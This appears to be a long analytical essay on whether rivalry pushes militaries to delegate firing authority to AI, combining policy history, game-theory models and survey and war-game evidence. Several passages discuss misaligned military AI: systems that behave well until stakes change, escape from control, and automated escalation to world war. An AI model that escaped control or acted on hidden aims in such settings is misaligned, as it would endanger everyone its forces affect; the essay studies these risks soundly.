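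Vincent (2026) obtained the project's one-page memo of November 30 and reported on it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The memo sets October 1, 2027, as the date for a first working version of the command, and January 7, 2027, as the deadline for sending the president a nominee to lead it. According to the memo, if Congress does not act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". These are the kinds of authority a military service has over money, equipment and personnel, and the secretary would delegate them to people, not machines.

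Buying more autonomous weapons will still affect decisions about force. On October 1 the Army ordered its organizations to speed up fielding of "autonomous fires" and other robotic systems by fiscal year 2028. Once a unit has such weapons, its commander needs only permission to let them fire on their own.

Procedures can have a similar effect. A Pentagon memorandum on weapons against drones, summarized in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, expressly leaves the policies on operational use unchanged, but tells officials to treat delay as an operational risk and generally to finish legal reviews within ten days. An official who refuses a request must send a written explanation to a task force. The summary mentions no such duty for an official who approves one. If refusing is more trouble than approving,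 officials will probably approve more requests, even though no rule about authority has changed.

### A supplier that refused

Companies that supply AI to militaries may also set limits on its use. When the Pentagon demanded that suppliers accept "any lawful use", Anthropic refused to drop its limits on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March 2026, the department took what the Arms Control Association calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company. According to a C4ISRNET headline at the start of October, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic.

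Trump's June memorandum generalized the Pentagon's position. Contracts must now ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system the military depends on, and agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. The change is meant to keep suppliers from switching off a commander's software during a battle, but it also removes a check from outside the chain of command. If the military later loosened its own rules, a supplier would find it harder to object.

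Anthropic's refusal showed that a company will sometimes accept a serious commercial loss over whether AI may give orders to fire, and that the government could find other suppliers. The refusal did not stop AI from giving such orders, because the Pentagon maintained that its AI was not doing so anyway.

### Chinese and Russian rules

China has no publicly known equivalent of Directive 3000.09. The nearest thing to published rules on command is a trial outline for joint operations, which the Central Military Commission put into force in November 2020. The PLA announced the outline but did not release its text, so outsiders cannot tell whether it mentions AI or whether the PLA has changed it since.

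The papers China does publish are addressed to other governments. In a December 2021 position paper, it called for human control of weapon systems that use AI. In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks on conventional weapons, it proposed a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described as weapons that are lethal and indiscriminate, operate with no human control at any stage, cannot be stopped once started, and learn on their own in ways that go beyond what people expect.

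If a weapon must have all of these features to be banned, the ban would cover almost nothing. It would not cover the V2U, which shows no sign of learning in flight. The same paper describes acceptable weapons as ones that people can suspend at any time, which would exclude a V2U without a modem. The Chinese text therefore neither condemns nor approves a wide range of weapons, including the systems that armies are most likely to build.

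Russia's 2022 concept is the closest thing it has to a public policy on military AI. In Geneva, Russian diplomats accept human control in principle but insist that each country decide what form it takes. No public Russian order identifies who authorized crews to launch V2U drones that nobody could recall. Russian practice may have loosened without a change in the written rules, or under an unpublished one.

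### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

On November 16, 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and, according to the White House account, "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is the only entry in the timeline that records an agreement between the two countries.

The United States, Britain and France had made similar commitments in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official urged China and Russia to match them. In September 2024 China declined to endorse a military AI document, drafted at a summit in Seoul, that contained a comparable commitment. Two months later, Xi agreed to a similar commitment with Biden. The timeline therefore includes a case of one rival adopting another's restraint.

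The Lima statement probably changed little for China, which already requires its top leaders to authorize a nuclear strike. It is also narrower than the American commitment of 2022, which covered every action "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision. If software reports incoming missiles, estimates that they will land in ten minutes and recommends a launch, a president who follows its advice has still made the decision, which satisfies the Lima statement. The Senate committee's draft has a similar gap, since it would ban AI from deciding to launch but not from choosing nuclear targets. Russia has not joined the statement. Its published nuclear doctrine, which Putin revised three days after the Lima meeting, reserves the decision for the president and does not mention AI.

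The American position has since become less clear. In October 2024 Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI, and the accompanying framework barred agencies from removing the human in the loop for nuclear decisions. Trump's June 2026 memorandum rescinds Biden's "and associated guidance", which appears to include the framework. The public part of the new memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons, though a classified annex may. The government therefore appears to have withdrawn the written prohibition without publishing a replacement. Other commitments to human control remain, and nobody has suggested that the United States wants to give AI nuclear launch authority.

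### Reading the timeline

Four of the ten American steps mention rivals. Biden's 2024 memorandum warned of losing ground to competitors but still imposed limits, so a rule that mentions rivals can still be restrictive. The other three are the strategy, the targeting manual and Trump's memorandum, all from the first half of 2026. Only Trump's memorandum accuses rivals of neglecting human oversight. The strategy and the manual cite what rivals' AI can do.

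None of those three has yet changed a published military rule on who may fire. The clearest loosening came in 2023, when the Pentagon widened the exemption for defensive weapons without naming a rival. This is the reverse of what a ratchet should produce. The mismatch may only reflect timing, because the revised directive, where a rival's influence on the rule would most likely appear, has not been published.

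A second difficulty is that the same administration produced all three of the 2026 documents, so a change of government would explain the cluster about as well as a change in Chinese or Russian behavior. In his memorandum, Trump blames his predecessors before he mentions competitors. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* records an older version of the argument, in which American leaders say they may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if competitors choose to do so. The idea was therefore available long before 2026, but officials had not yet used it to rewrite the rule.

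Public evidence cannot establish whether the American doctrine led China or Russia to loosen its own rules. If the PLA had loosened its firing rules a year before or after that doctrine, no public document would show it. The Russian evidence is a weapon with no accompanying rule, and Russia's motives for that weapon came from the war in Ukraine.

Trump withdrew Biden's limits about nineteen months after Biden set them. No government has publicly reversed a loosening of its rules. This fits the last step of the ratchet argument, but the evidence is only one withdrawn restraint and one loosening that has lasted since 2023. The Senate's provisions would be the first large step toward tighter American rules since 2012, and they would take effect while officials were still describing military AI as a race.

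## Models of when a rival's delegation makes delegation pay

Governments have cited speed, bureaucracy and rivals' AI when changing their rules. Formal models can show when a rival's delegation would make it worthwhile to delegate too, and when delegating would be hard to undo.

### The security dilemma

The underlying idea is older than AI. In *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950), the political scientist John Herz described groups that live side by side with no authority above them. Each gathers power because it fears attack. This makes the others less secure, so they "prepare for the worst" by gathering power too, and none of them ends up feeling safe. This can happen even if none of them wants a war.

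Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, used two games to work out when this problem is severe. In the Stag Hunt, hunters who all stay at their posts catch a stag. A hunter who leaves to chase a rabbit gets a smaller meal and ruins the hunt for the others. Everyone prefers the stag, so a hunter leaves only if he fears that somebody else will. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does best by defecting while the other cooperates, and in a single round both defect whatever they expect the other to do.

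Two militaries are in a Stag Hunt if each prefers to keep people in command as long as the other does, so each can make delegation less likely by reassuring the other. If each would rather be the only one with automated forces, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and reassurance alone won't keep them from delegating.

Jervis found a real planner ranking such outcomes in a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built a railway, it would gain an advantage. If only Russia did, Britain would be much worse off. If both did, both would have spent money and neither would be better off. The planner concluded that Britain should build, but Jervis points out that the memorandum never mentioned the possibility that neither side would.

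In May 2016, Robert Work asked how the United States would respond "if our competitors go to Terminators" that make faster decisions, "even if they're bad". Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, quotes the remark and calls the situation a classic security dilemma. Work's question does not address how likely competitors are to adopt such systems.

According to Jervis, the fear of being exploited drives the dilemma most strongly. A state that could survive being cheated can wait and see what its rival does. Some Americans opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb because they believed the country would be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead for a while. Similarly, an army that keeps its automated forces under human approval can wait, provided it could remove that requirement in time. But its rival will see forces that could start acting on their own at any moment.

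Jervis also warned that a government that thinks its own peaceful intentions are obvious will treat a rival's fearful reaction as proof of aggression. An American official who is sure everyone knows the Pentagon keeps people in charge would probably make this mistake about Chinese delegation. But mistaking an aggressor for a frightened state can be worse. In the 1930s British leaders treated Hitler as an insecure ruler with limited grievances, and Jervis thinks their policy helped destroy Europe.

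### The race to build AI first

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled a contest in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. It works as follows:

1. Each team has a level of skill, drawn at random between zero and some maximum.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest score, which is skill minus safety, wins the race.
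4. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity toward the rival, so a team with an enmity of 1 thinks losing the race is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. In one case, no team knows any team's skill, including its own. A team that cuts its safety slightly is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. These effects balance when safety equals the maximum skill divided by the product of the number of teams and their enmity. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a maximum skill of 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

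They also solved the model for teams that know their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Maximum skill | No team knows any skill | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

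Danger falls when skill matters more or the teams dislike each other less, and it usually rises when there are more teams. Surprisingly, it is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, because a leader who knows that a competitor is close behind has a reason to cut precautions.

This can be reconciled with Jervis's view that inspections could ease the security dilemma, because Armstrong's teams learn how capable their rivals are, while Jervis's inspectors learn whether a rival is cooperating. A military that publicizes how fast its software performed in an exercise may therefore speed up a contest. One that could prove a person approved every strike might slow it down, but restraint is much harder to advertise than capability.

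The race model fits military command only loosely, because a race has one prize and a finish line, whereas an army that automates its air defenses a year after its rival loses something but not everything. Armstrong and colleagues also describe a "ratchet effect", in which each team cuts safety a little in response to the others until they reach the equilibrium. This explains how the teams get there but not why they would stay, since if their enmity fell, the equilibrium would become safer and they could restore their precautions. A ratchet in command authority would also need something that makes delegation hard to reverse.

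### A small model of delegation

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. A state decides whether to let software take some military decision, and it believes with probability *p* that its rival has already done so. Four quantities matter:

- *c* is the cost of delegating, in accidents or lost control.
- *g* is the gain from delegating while the rival holds back.
- *s* is the cost of holding back while the rival delegates.
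- *e* is the extra risk if both delegate, because two automated forces may set each other off.

| | Rival holds back | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 0 | −*s* |
| **State delegates** | *g* − *c* | −*c* − *e* |

When each column is weighted by its probability, the state does better by delegating if (1 − *p*)*g* + *p*(*s* − *e*) > *c*. If *c* is 5 and *e* is 2, three states with different values of *g* and *s* behave quite differently.

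| State | *g* | *s* | Benefit to compare with *c* = 5 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frightened | 2 | 10 | 2 + 6*p* | Delegates only if *p* is above 0.5 |
| Tempted | 6 | 10 | 6 + 2*p* | Always delegates |
| Secure | 2 | 6 | 2 + 2*p* | Never delegates |

The frightened state is in a Stag Hunt. Its best outcome, worth 0, is for both sides to hold back, and if both delegate, each gets −7. Suppose two such states are both content to keep people in charge. Analysts in one of them misread a rival officer's forecast as an order and raise their estimate of *p* from 0.3 to 0.6, so their government delegates. The rival discovers this, becomes almost certain that it faces automated forces, and delegates too. Both are worse off, and the analysts' mistaken estimate now looks correct.

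The tempted state is in a Prisoner's Dilemma. It delegates even if it is certain that its rival has not, so the rival's behavior doesn't affect its choice. Its officials might still cite the rival as a reason, and an outsider who saw it delegate shortly after its rival could easily mistake it for a frightened state.

The secure state does not delegate even if it is certain that its rival has, because its loss would be 7 if it delegated and 6 if it did not.

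A rival's delegation can also make a state less willing to delegate. If *g* and *s* are both 6, the benefit is 6 − 2*p*, and the state delegates only if *p* is below 0.5. Jervis calls this game Chicken. Each side wants to be the only one that delegates but fears the result if both do, so each tries to commit first.

The ratchet therefore moves forward only if delegating alone is not worthwhile (*g* < *c*) and being left behind is worse than joining in (*s* > *c* + *e*). Anyone who claims that rivalry is pushing armies to delegate is claiming that both conditions hold for those armies.

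### Why going back costs more

Suppose a state that has delegated loses *k* if it takes the authority back. It will return to human control only if the benefit of delegating falls below *c* − *k*. For the frightened state with *k* = 2, this requires 2 + 6*p* < 3, so *p* must be below about 0.17. If *k* is 3 or more, the state never goes back, even if it becomes certain that its rival has kept people in charge.

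Delegation works as a ratchet when *p* is between 0.17 and 0.5. If two otherwise identical states both put *p* at 0.3, but one delegated during an earlier scare, that state will stay automated while the other keeps people in charge. Correcting the intelligence mistake that caused the scare would not be enough to undo the decision.

One source of *k* is the loss of trained people. An army that replaces 300 drone pilots with 30 supervisors would have to recruit and train 270 people to reverse the change, and the instructors may have left too. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses "enfeeblement" for a broader version of this problem, in which people come to depend on AI for mental work they used to do themselves.

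Equipment is another cause. The Russian V2U drones recovered in late 2025 had no modem, so an order requiring a person to approve each target could not have been carried out until someone fitted one. An army that buys ten drones for every operator has made a similar choice, because its operators could not approve each drone's attacks even if the links worked.

Faster combat also makes reversal harder. Once both sides plan their operations around reactions that take seconds, a force that returns to human approval has to fight more slowly than its enemy. Strictly speaking, this raises *s*, the loss from holding back against a rival that delegates, but the effect is similar. If *s* rises from 10 to 12, the frightened state returns to human control only if *p* is below 0.125.

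Jervis observed that when a great power retreats, others may see weakness and try to take advantage, although they would attach no importance to the same retreat by a small state. A president who restored human approval could be accused of weakness at home and abroad.

Armies can lower these costs in advance by keeping some operators in training and leaving the modems in. They can also put an end date on each grant of authority, as in the order that let the imaginary coastal battery fire until dawn. The delegation then ends automatically unless somebody signs a new order.

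The size of the ratchet also depends on how far ahead a government looks, because it bears *k* once but the risks of delegation every year. If the model's other quantities are yearly and the frightened state spreads a *k* of 3 over ten years, it reverses the delegation once *p* falls below 0.45, so the gap is quite small. A defense secretary who expects to serve for two years has much less reason to accept the disruption. But a government that foresees *k* has a reason to be more careful before it delegates.

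### Where machine speed is worth having

The values of *g* and *s* depend heavily on what the software decides. Suppose a missile flying at 300 meters per second appears 15 kilometers from a ship. It will arrive in 50 seconds, so an officer who takes 20 seconds to approve a shot uses 40% of the time available. Now suppose an admiral spends an hour deciding whether to send a ship 200 nautical miles, a voyage of ten hours at 20 knots. If software made the decision instantly, the ship would arrive about 9% sooner, a gain that is seldom large enough to justify handing over the decision.

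Scharre accepts that speed already makes automation necessary for defending ships, bases and vehicles against nearby rockets and missiles, but he considers extending machine control to wider areas of war a much bigger step. He argued in 2021 that, given the limits of AI, people and machines would make the best decisions together, and that the main advantage of software acting alone was speed.

Missile defense is a poor example of the ratchet, however, because the defender gains from automation whether or not its rival has delegated anything, as in the American AI commission's case for automated defenses. The defender is therefore a tempted state rather than a frightened one.

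Cyberattacks are different, because software can carry out many of its decisions without waiting for ships or fuel. In an interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre expected AI adoption to be fastest and most dangerous there. Network operations already run at machine speed, so a human defender who must approve each response could fall far behind an automated attacker, which is close to the frightened state's position.

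Speed at lower levels can also put pressure on senior commanders. If batteries on both sides fight in seconds, a battle may be over before the theater commander hears that it has begun. Scharre worries that political leaders would then find it hard to limit or end a war, since their own forces would act faster than they could decide. Generals might respond by automating their own decisions or by setting tighter limits on the batteries in advance.

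### What a rival can see

The states in the model respond to *p*, but delegation is hard to observe from outside. Scharre points out that AI systems cannot be counted as easily as ships or ballistic missiles. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) make the same point in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They add that existing measures of AI capability are imprecise and often misleading, so two governments could disagree about which of them is ahead.

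To see the effect on *p*, suppose an American analyst thinks there is a 40% chance that China has let certain missile batteries fire without human approval. Satellite photographs then show highly automated launchers. The analyst thinks there is an 80% chance of seeing such launchers if China has delegated and a 60% chance if it has not, because crews who approve every shot use them too. His estimate should rise only to 47%. If the evidence were instead a captured launcher with no communication link, which he would expect in 80% of cases with delegation and 10% without, his estimate should rise to 84%.

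Reassurance faces the same difficulty. To lower its estimate from 0.5 to below 0.17, the frightened state needs evidence at least five times as likely to come from a rival that has kept people in charge as from one that has not. A newspaper article affirming the commander's authority is much weaker evidence, because a government that had secretly delegated would probably print it too.

Inspections could in principle provide better evidence, but an army could change a battery's settings an hour after an inspection, and it is unlikely to give its rival access to its targeting software. Jervis suggested splitting a large bargain into many small ones, so that each side can see whether the other has kept its word before risking more. Two armies could try this by exchanging records from a few systems, although records can be forged.

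Secrecy weakens the ratchet in one respect, because a rival that never learns of a delegation cannot respond to it. The chain would then stop at the second of its five links.

### Who counts the risk of misalignment

Misalignment belongs in *c*, along with ordinary accidents. If it adds at least 3 points to the 5 used above, neither the frightened nor the tempted state gains from delegating, whatever its rival does. If American and Chinese developers train their models in similar ways, misalignment could raise *c* for both countries, giving each its own reason not to delegate.

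It is doubtful that planners take this risk into account. Scharre told TIME that his concern about accidents with powerful AI was a minority view in the national security community, which prioritizes staying ahead of competitors. In his January 2026 memorandum, Hegseth ranked the risks of moving slowly above those of "imperfect alignment", though it is unclear what he meant by the phrase. Scharre took a narrower view of the danger in 2019. CNAS (2019) summarized his argument as being that there was "no need to fear a robot uprising" and that the threat came from people rushing to deploy unsafe systems.

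Armed forces are also used to accidents. Scharre reports that more than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war between 2006 and 2020, nearly 32% of all deaths in the forces. Officers who accept such losses as part of the job may treat misalignment as another kind of accident. But they learn accident rates from experience, and a system that behaves well until the stakes change would give them no earlier failures to learn from.

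If planners underestimate the cost *c*, they may delegate when they would do better not to. If the frightened state puts *c* at 3 when it is really 5, it delegates at any *p* above 0.17 instead of 0.5. Safety research can make delegation either less or more likely. Research that shows planners the full cost makes them more cautious, while research that reduces *c* from 5 to 4 makes delegation safer but also more attractive, lowering the threshold to 0.33.

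The model also treats each side's losses as separate, which may be wrong for the worst outcomes. Suppose that all of *c* is the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy both countries, and that both sides' systems share a flaw that would cause it. A state that believes its rival has delegated already faces that risk and adds nothing to it by delegating too. Its threshold falls from 0.5 to about 0.27. A shared risk gives both countries a strong reason to agree on restraint, but a government that has given up on agreement may use it as an excuse to delegate.

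### Whether "arms race" is the right name

Scharre argues against the term "arms race" using a definition by the political scientist Michael Wallace. In an arms race, rivalry makes the military spending of two or more countries grow abnormally fast, at more than 10% a year compared with a usual 4% or 5%. Scharre cites an estimate that the Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research and development in the 2020 fiscal year, around 0.7% of its budget. In a later interview with Rodriguez, he put AI's share at roughly 1% and described an "adoption competition" over which armed forces can best reorganize themselves to use the technology. He also notes that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, not a weapon.

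He is probably right about spending, although the 2020 estimate is old. But money is a poor measure of delegation. Changing a setting so that a battery fires unless someone cancels costs almost nothing, so two countries could delegate a great deal of authority with little change in their budgets. Scharre allows for something like this, since he thinks a contest in speed resembles an arms race in the biologists' sense, where predators and prey keep evolving in response to each other and neither gains a lasting advantage.

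The name matters because officials who believe they are in a race may raise their estimate of *p* and also cut testing, which raises the real *c*. Scharre's example of haste is the V-22 Osprey, a tiltrotor aircraft. Under schedule pressure, the program carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 service members. The program manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign rival, so a race is only one reason a military might hurry.

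Scharre also identifies pressures against delegation. Commanders want weapons they can trust and effective control over their own troops, whatever the enemy does. In the model, *c* is high for such commanders.

### Safety scenarios that depend on rivalry

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025), which collects ways AI might lead to the death of almost everyone, contains the scenario closest to command authority. In it, rival states guard their borders with millions of drones, too many for people to control, so software takes over. During negotiations, leaders show toughness by tightening their "red lines" and programming them into the drones. An incursion then triggers an automatic counterattack that is too strong and crosses another red line. Leaders find this difficult to undo, and trying to do so makes them look weak to their own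 citizens. The fighting spreads into a world war.

The drones in the story follow the rules their leaders wrote, so the story doesn't require any machine to have aims of its own. In the model's terms, *e* is much larger than either side expected. If *e* were 5 instead of 2, the frightened state would have no reason to delegate at any value of *p*.

Critch and Tsimerman present the scenario as possible but don't estimate its probability. It requires leaders to let software decide when to widen a war, and even the Chinese officers who wanted to automate air defense reserved such decisions for people. A government could also stop the automated exchange on its own by programming its drones to answer an incursion once and then wait for orders. Scharre describes a similar safeguard in financial markets, where regulators halt trading automatically if prices move too fast. No regulator can impose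 such a halt on rival armies, and a government might fear that its enemy would exploit the pause.

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race to build AI more capable than people: a rival might win, the race might cause a war, and everyone might lose control of the technology. Competitors would have less time and money for safety research and be less willing to cooperate on it. They quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials could come to tolerate a "double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative was falling behind. Officials who reasoned like that would be treating *s* as almost unlimited.

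They acknowledge that China does not appear to be racing toward superintelligence, which weakens their argument. They think American technology companies and officials have built up much of the story that it is. The race is therefore a poor description of the present, but the frightened state shows how a false story about a race could become true.

Another objection comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued in 2024 that the United States should race because a healthy lead would give it time to make AI safe. The 2013 model partly supports him, since the leader's safety level rises in proportion to its lead when every team's skill is known. But the gap between American and Chinese AI models has been narrow, and Rendall and his co-authors doubt that an American government would use its lead for safety or that China would accept falling behind.

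Their race is to build AI, not to let it command troops, though they expect the race to speed up the automation of war and shorten the time leaders have in a crisis. The race matters most to command authority if the winner puts a misaligned system in charge of weapons.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) deals instead with smaller wars. A government under attack may deploy AI that it knows is unsafe because it is short of time and people. In a long war, it may use AI in place of officials and staff officers, which would give a misaligned system more information and power. Leaders who expect a decisive advantage may also deploy AI early in ways that are hard to reverse.

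The three researchers call this the most speculative part of their study. It depends on smaller states obtaining AI capable enough to escape control, and on safety measures greatly reducing speed or performance. An army may prefer a weaker system that behaves predictably. Russia's V2U fits the part about shortages, although its software is too simple to escape control. The jamming and shortage of trained soldiers that led to the V2U would have raised *g* for Russia even if Russia had been certain that Ukraine kept a person in charge of every drone.

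## Survey experiments and war games

In the threshold model, a state that would rather keep people in command may still delegate once it is sure enough that its rival has. Survey experiments can test whether real people react this way. Researchers give randomly chosen respondents a piece of information, such as news that a rival is building autonomous weapons, and compare their answers with everyone else's. Because the choice is random, a large enough difference in the answers can be attributed to the information. Most respondents in these studies are American civilians, and a few are officers. None of the studies below surveyed the officials who write rules such as Directive 3000.09.

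### Americans told about rivals' weapons

The political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed Americans in 2013 to test a claim by campaigners that the public was revolted by "killer robots". Carpenter reported in *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons* (2013) that people with military ties opposed the weapons more than other Americans did, and that active-duty troops opposed them most.

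Michael Horowitz, who later ran the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 revision of the directive, thought this opposition depended on how the question was asked. He repeated a version of Carpenter's question and gave some respondents more context. *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (Horowitz, 2016) found that Americans became more willing to develop autonomous weapons when they heard that others were developing them, and more willing to use them when this would protect American troops. Horowitz later said that people's moral qualms "all of a sudden" go away once they hear adversaries already have the technology, according to The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*.

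Carpenter criticized his method in *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016). The two were partly asking different questions. Mentioning a rival may distort a survey of what people think about the weapons themselves, but a test of the ratchet has to vary whether a rival is mentioned.

A 2025 poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit, found that 39% of Americans supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48% opposed it. When Gallup asked people to suppose that other nations developed them first, support rose to 53%. The share who strongly supported development rose from 12% to 25%, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025).

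Assuming that nobody who wants these weapons would stop wanting them if another country went first, 39% of Americans want them whatever other countries do, 14% want them only if another country goes first, and 47% are opposed or undecided either way. Only the 14% respond to a rival as the ratchet requires, but they are enough to raise support from a minority to a 53% majority. However, this was a poll and not an experiment, and people who answered both questions may have changed their answer because they thought the second question called for it.

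The preprint *AI on the Battlefield* comes closer to replicating Horowitz. It surveyed 2,500 Americans and told some of them that other countries were already developing lethal autonomous weapons. This raised support for the weapons, and the preprint concludes that security concerns can override opposition to a taboo weapon. But support rose whether the other countries were rivals or allies. Few Americans would feel threatened by an ally's weapons, so fear can't easily explain the increase when the countries were allies. Some respondents may have found the weapons more acceptable once they heard that other governments were building them.

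In the same experiment, hearing about competitors did not change support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield, which is more encouraging for arms control. A respondent can consistently want her country to match a rival's weapons and want a treaty that covers both countries, as a player in a Stag Hunt would.

These studies mostly concern developing weapons, not letting them fire on their own. The public also has no direct say over the setting on a missile battery, but it has influence through Congress and elections, where a shift of 14 points could decide whether a looser rule meets resistance. The results suggest that citing China helps officials win support for programs they already want.

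### American officers

In October 2023 Paul Lushenko surveyed senior officers studying at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, the group from which the American military will draw its generals and admirals. Most were between 36 and 55 years old.

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge invented examples whose features vary at random. Each officer read about a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology against an equally matched enemy, then rated nine versions of the technology on a scale from strong distrust to strong trust, which Lushenko converted to run from 0 to 1. One of the nine features was which other country had adopted the technology (China, Russia, Turkey, France, Israel or Saudi Arabia).

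Contrary to his expectation, officers did not trust the technology more when adversaries also used it. Average trust was about 0.65 whichever country had it, while other features clearly affected trust.

| Feature of the technology | Comparison | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Other country using it | China or Russia against the rest | No reliable change |
| Autonomy | Full, against some human control | −0.09 |
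| Precision | Highest, against lowest | +0.11 |
| Regulation | International, against none | +0.09 |
| Contribution to the mission | High, against medium | +0.05 |
| Civilian deaths | Most, against 0–2 | −0.31 |

A fall of 0.09 is about a third of one step on the original five-point scale. Trust in fully autonomous systems still averaged 0.59, slightly above the midpoint. Officers also trusted manually operated systems less than those that shared control between people and software, so more human control did not always mean more trust. They objected most to full autonomy in strikes. One wrote that "AI should not have the final GO/NOGO decision".

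The experiment found no rival effect, which counts against the idea that officers will embrace autonomy because China has it. But it did not directly test delegation. Every officer was already imagining a war against a peer, so even those who read that France had the technology had a dangerous enemy in mind. The officers were told that another country used the technology, but not whether its commanders let the software decide. With six countries to compare, the experiment could also have failed to detect an effect of about 0.05.

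The choice of which outcome to measure matters even more. Lushenko defined trust as a willingness to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. A rival's purchase is little evidence of whether an American system works. An officer might distrust a system but switch it on anyway because he feared losing without it, and a question about trust would not measure that.

Some officers were less confident when adversaries used the technology. One reasoned that if China had adopted it, China might also have developed ways to counter it. This is a sensible military objection to copying a rival, but surveys of civilians tend to miss it because most civilians do not think about countermeasures. Lushenko also cites research in which soldiers preferred crewed aircraft to drones when troops on the ground were under fire. By contrast, the civilians Horowitz surveyed accepted autonomous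 weapons more readily when told the weapons would protect soldiers.

### Chinese and Russian respondents

No published experiment appears to have tested how Chinese or Russian officers respond when told about American delegation to AI. Surveys of the Chinese public show somewhat more support for autonomous weapons than surveys elsewhere.

Ondřej Rosendorf and three co-authors ran the same experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied what respondents learned about the risk of hitting the wrong target, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons*, information about the risk had similar effects in all four countries, and the type of enemy had no significant effect. Chinese respondents were the most supportive of autonomous weapons overall. Respondents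 weren't told whether the enemy had autonomous weapons, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about the pressure to match rivals.

An older poll of 26 countries included both China and Russia (Human Rights Watch, 2019). In China, 32% of respondents supported using lethal autonomous weapons in war and 60% opposed it, compared with 24% and 52% in the United States, according to Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Both shares were higher in China because only 8% of respondents there took neither side, versus 24% in the United States.

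The largest recent survey, reported in *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), covers China but not Russia. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries in January 2026. Respondents used a seven-point scale to rate six military uses of AI, from satellite image analysis to a defense system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The defense system was the least popular use in every country, but its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain, at 3.89. Overall support was higher in China and Taiwan than in Europe. Since Taiwan is a democracy that the PLA threatens, China's political system is unlikely to fully explain the higher support in China.

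The survey measured how far people trusted China, Russia and the United States to behave responsibly, but did not vary what they believed about rivals. Those who distrusted China were no more supportive of military AI than anyone else, even in Taiwan and the United States. In Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, people who distrusted Russia were slightly more supportive. The difference between complete trust and complete distrust was about 0.3 points on the seven-point scale. If fear of a rival strongly influenced ordinary people's views of military AI, the link between distrust and support should have been clearer.

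People who saw greater risks in AI, including loss of control and threats to humanity's existence, were somewhat more supportive of its military use, which cast doubt on the researchers' hypothesis. The link was stronger for the fully autonomous system. Jungherr and his co-authors suggest that this may reflect a security dilemma, in which people who think AI is dangerous also think it dangerous to be without it. They say they cannot tell from their data whether this is the reason or whether some people simply see AI as important in every respect, good and bad. A habit of giving high ratings to most questions could also contribute. If the security dilemma explanation is right, warnings about powerful AI could increase support for giving it weapons, at least among people who expect other countries to do so.

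### War games

In a war game, players make decisions for the two sides in an imaginary conflict, and each side faces the consequences of the other's moves. Researchers can therefore observe how one side's delegation to AI affects the other's, which they cannot do with a survey.

RAND, an American research organization that works for the Pentagon, used a war game to study deterrence between forces with fast autonomous systems. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), players could choose how much autonomy their systems had, and changed it to signal resolve and commitment. The speed of the systems then led to escalation the players had not intended.

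The players were using autonomy as a threat, a different motive from those in most arguments about the ratchet. A side that lets its weapons fire without approval gives up some of its ability to hold back, which may frighten the enemy into backing down, as in the game of Chicken. But the threat works only if the enemy knows about the setting and believes it. The organizers of a game can make sure of that, whereas a real commander would have to announce the change, and his rival might think he was bluffing.

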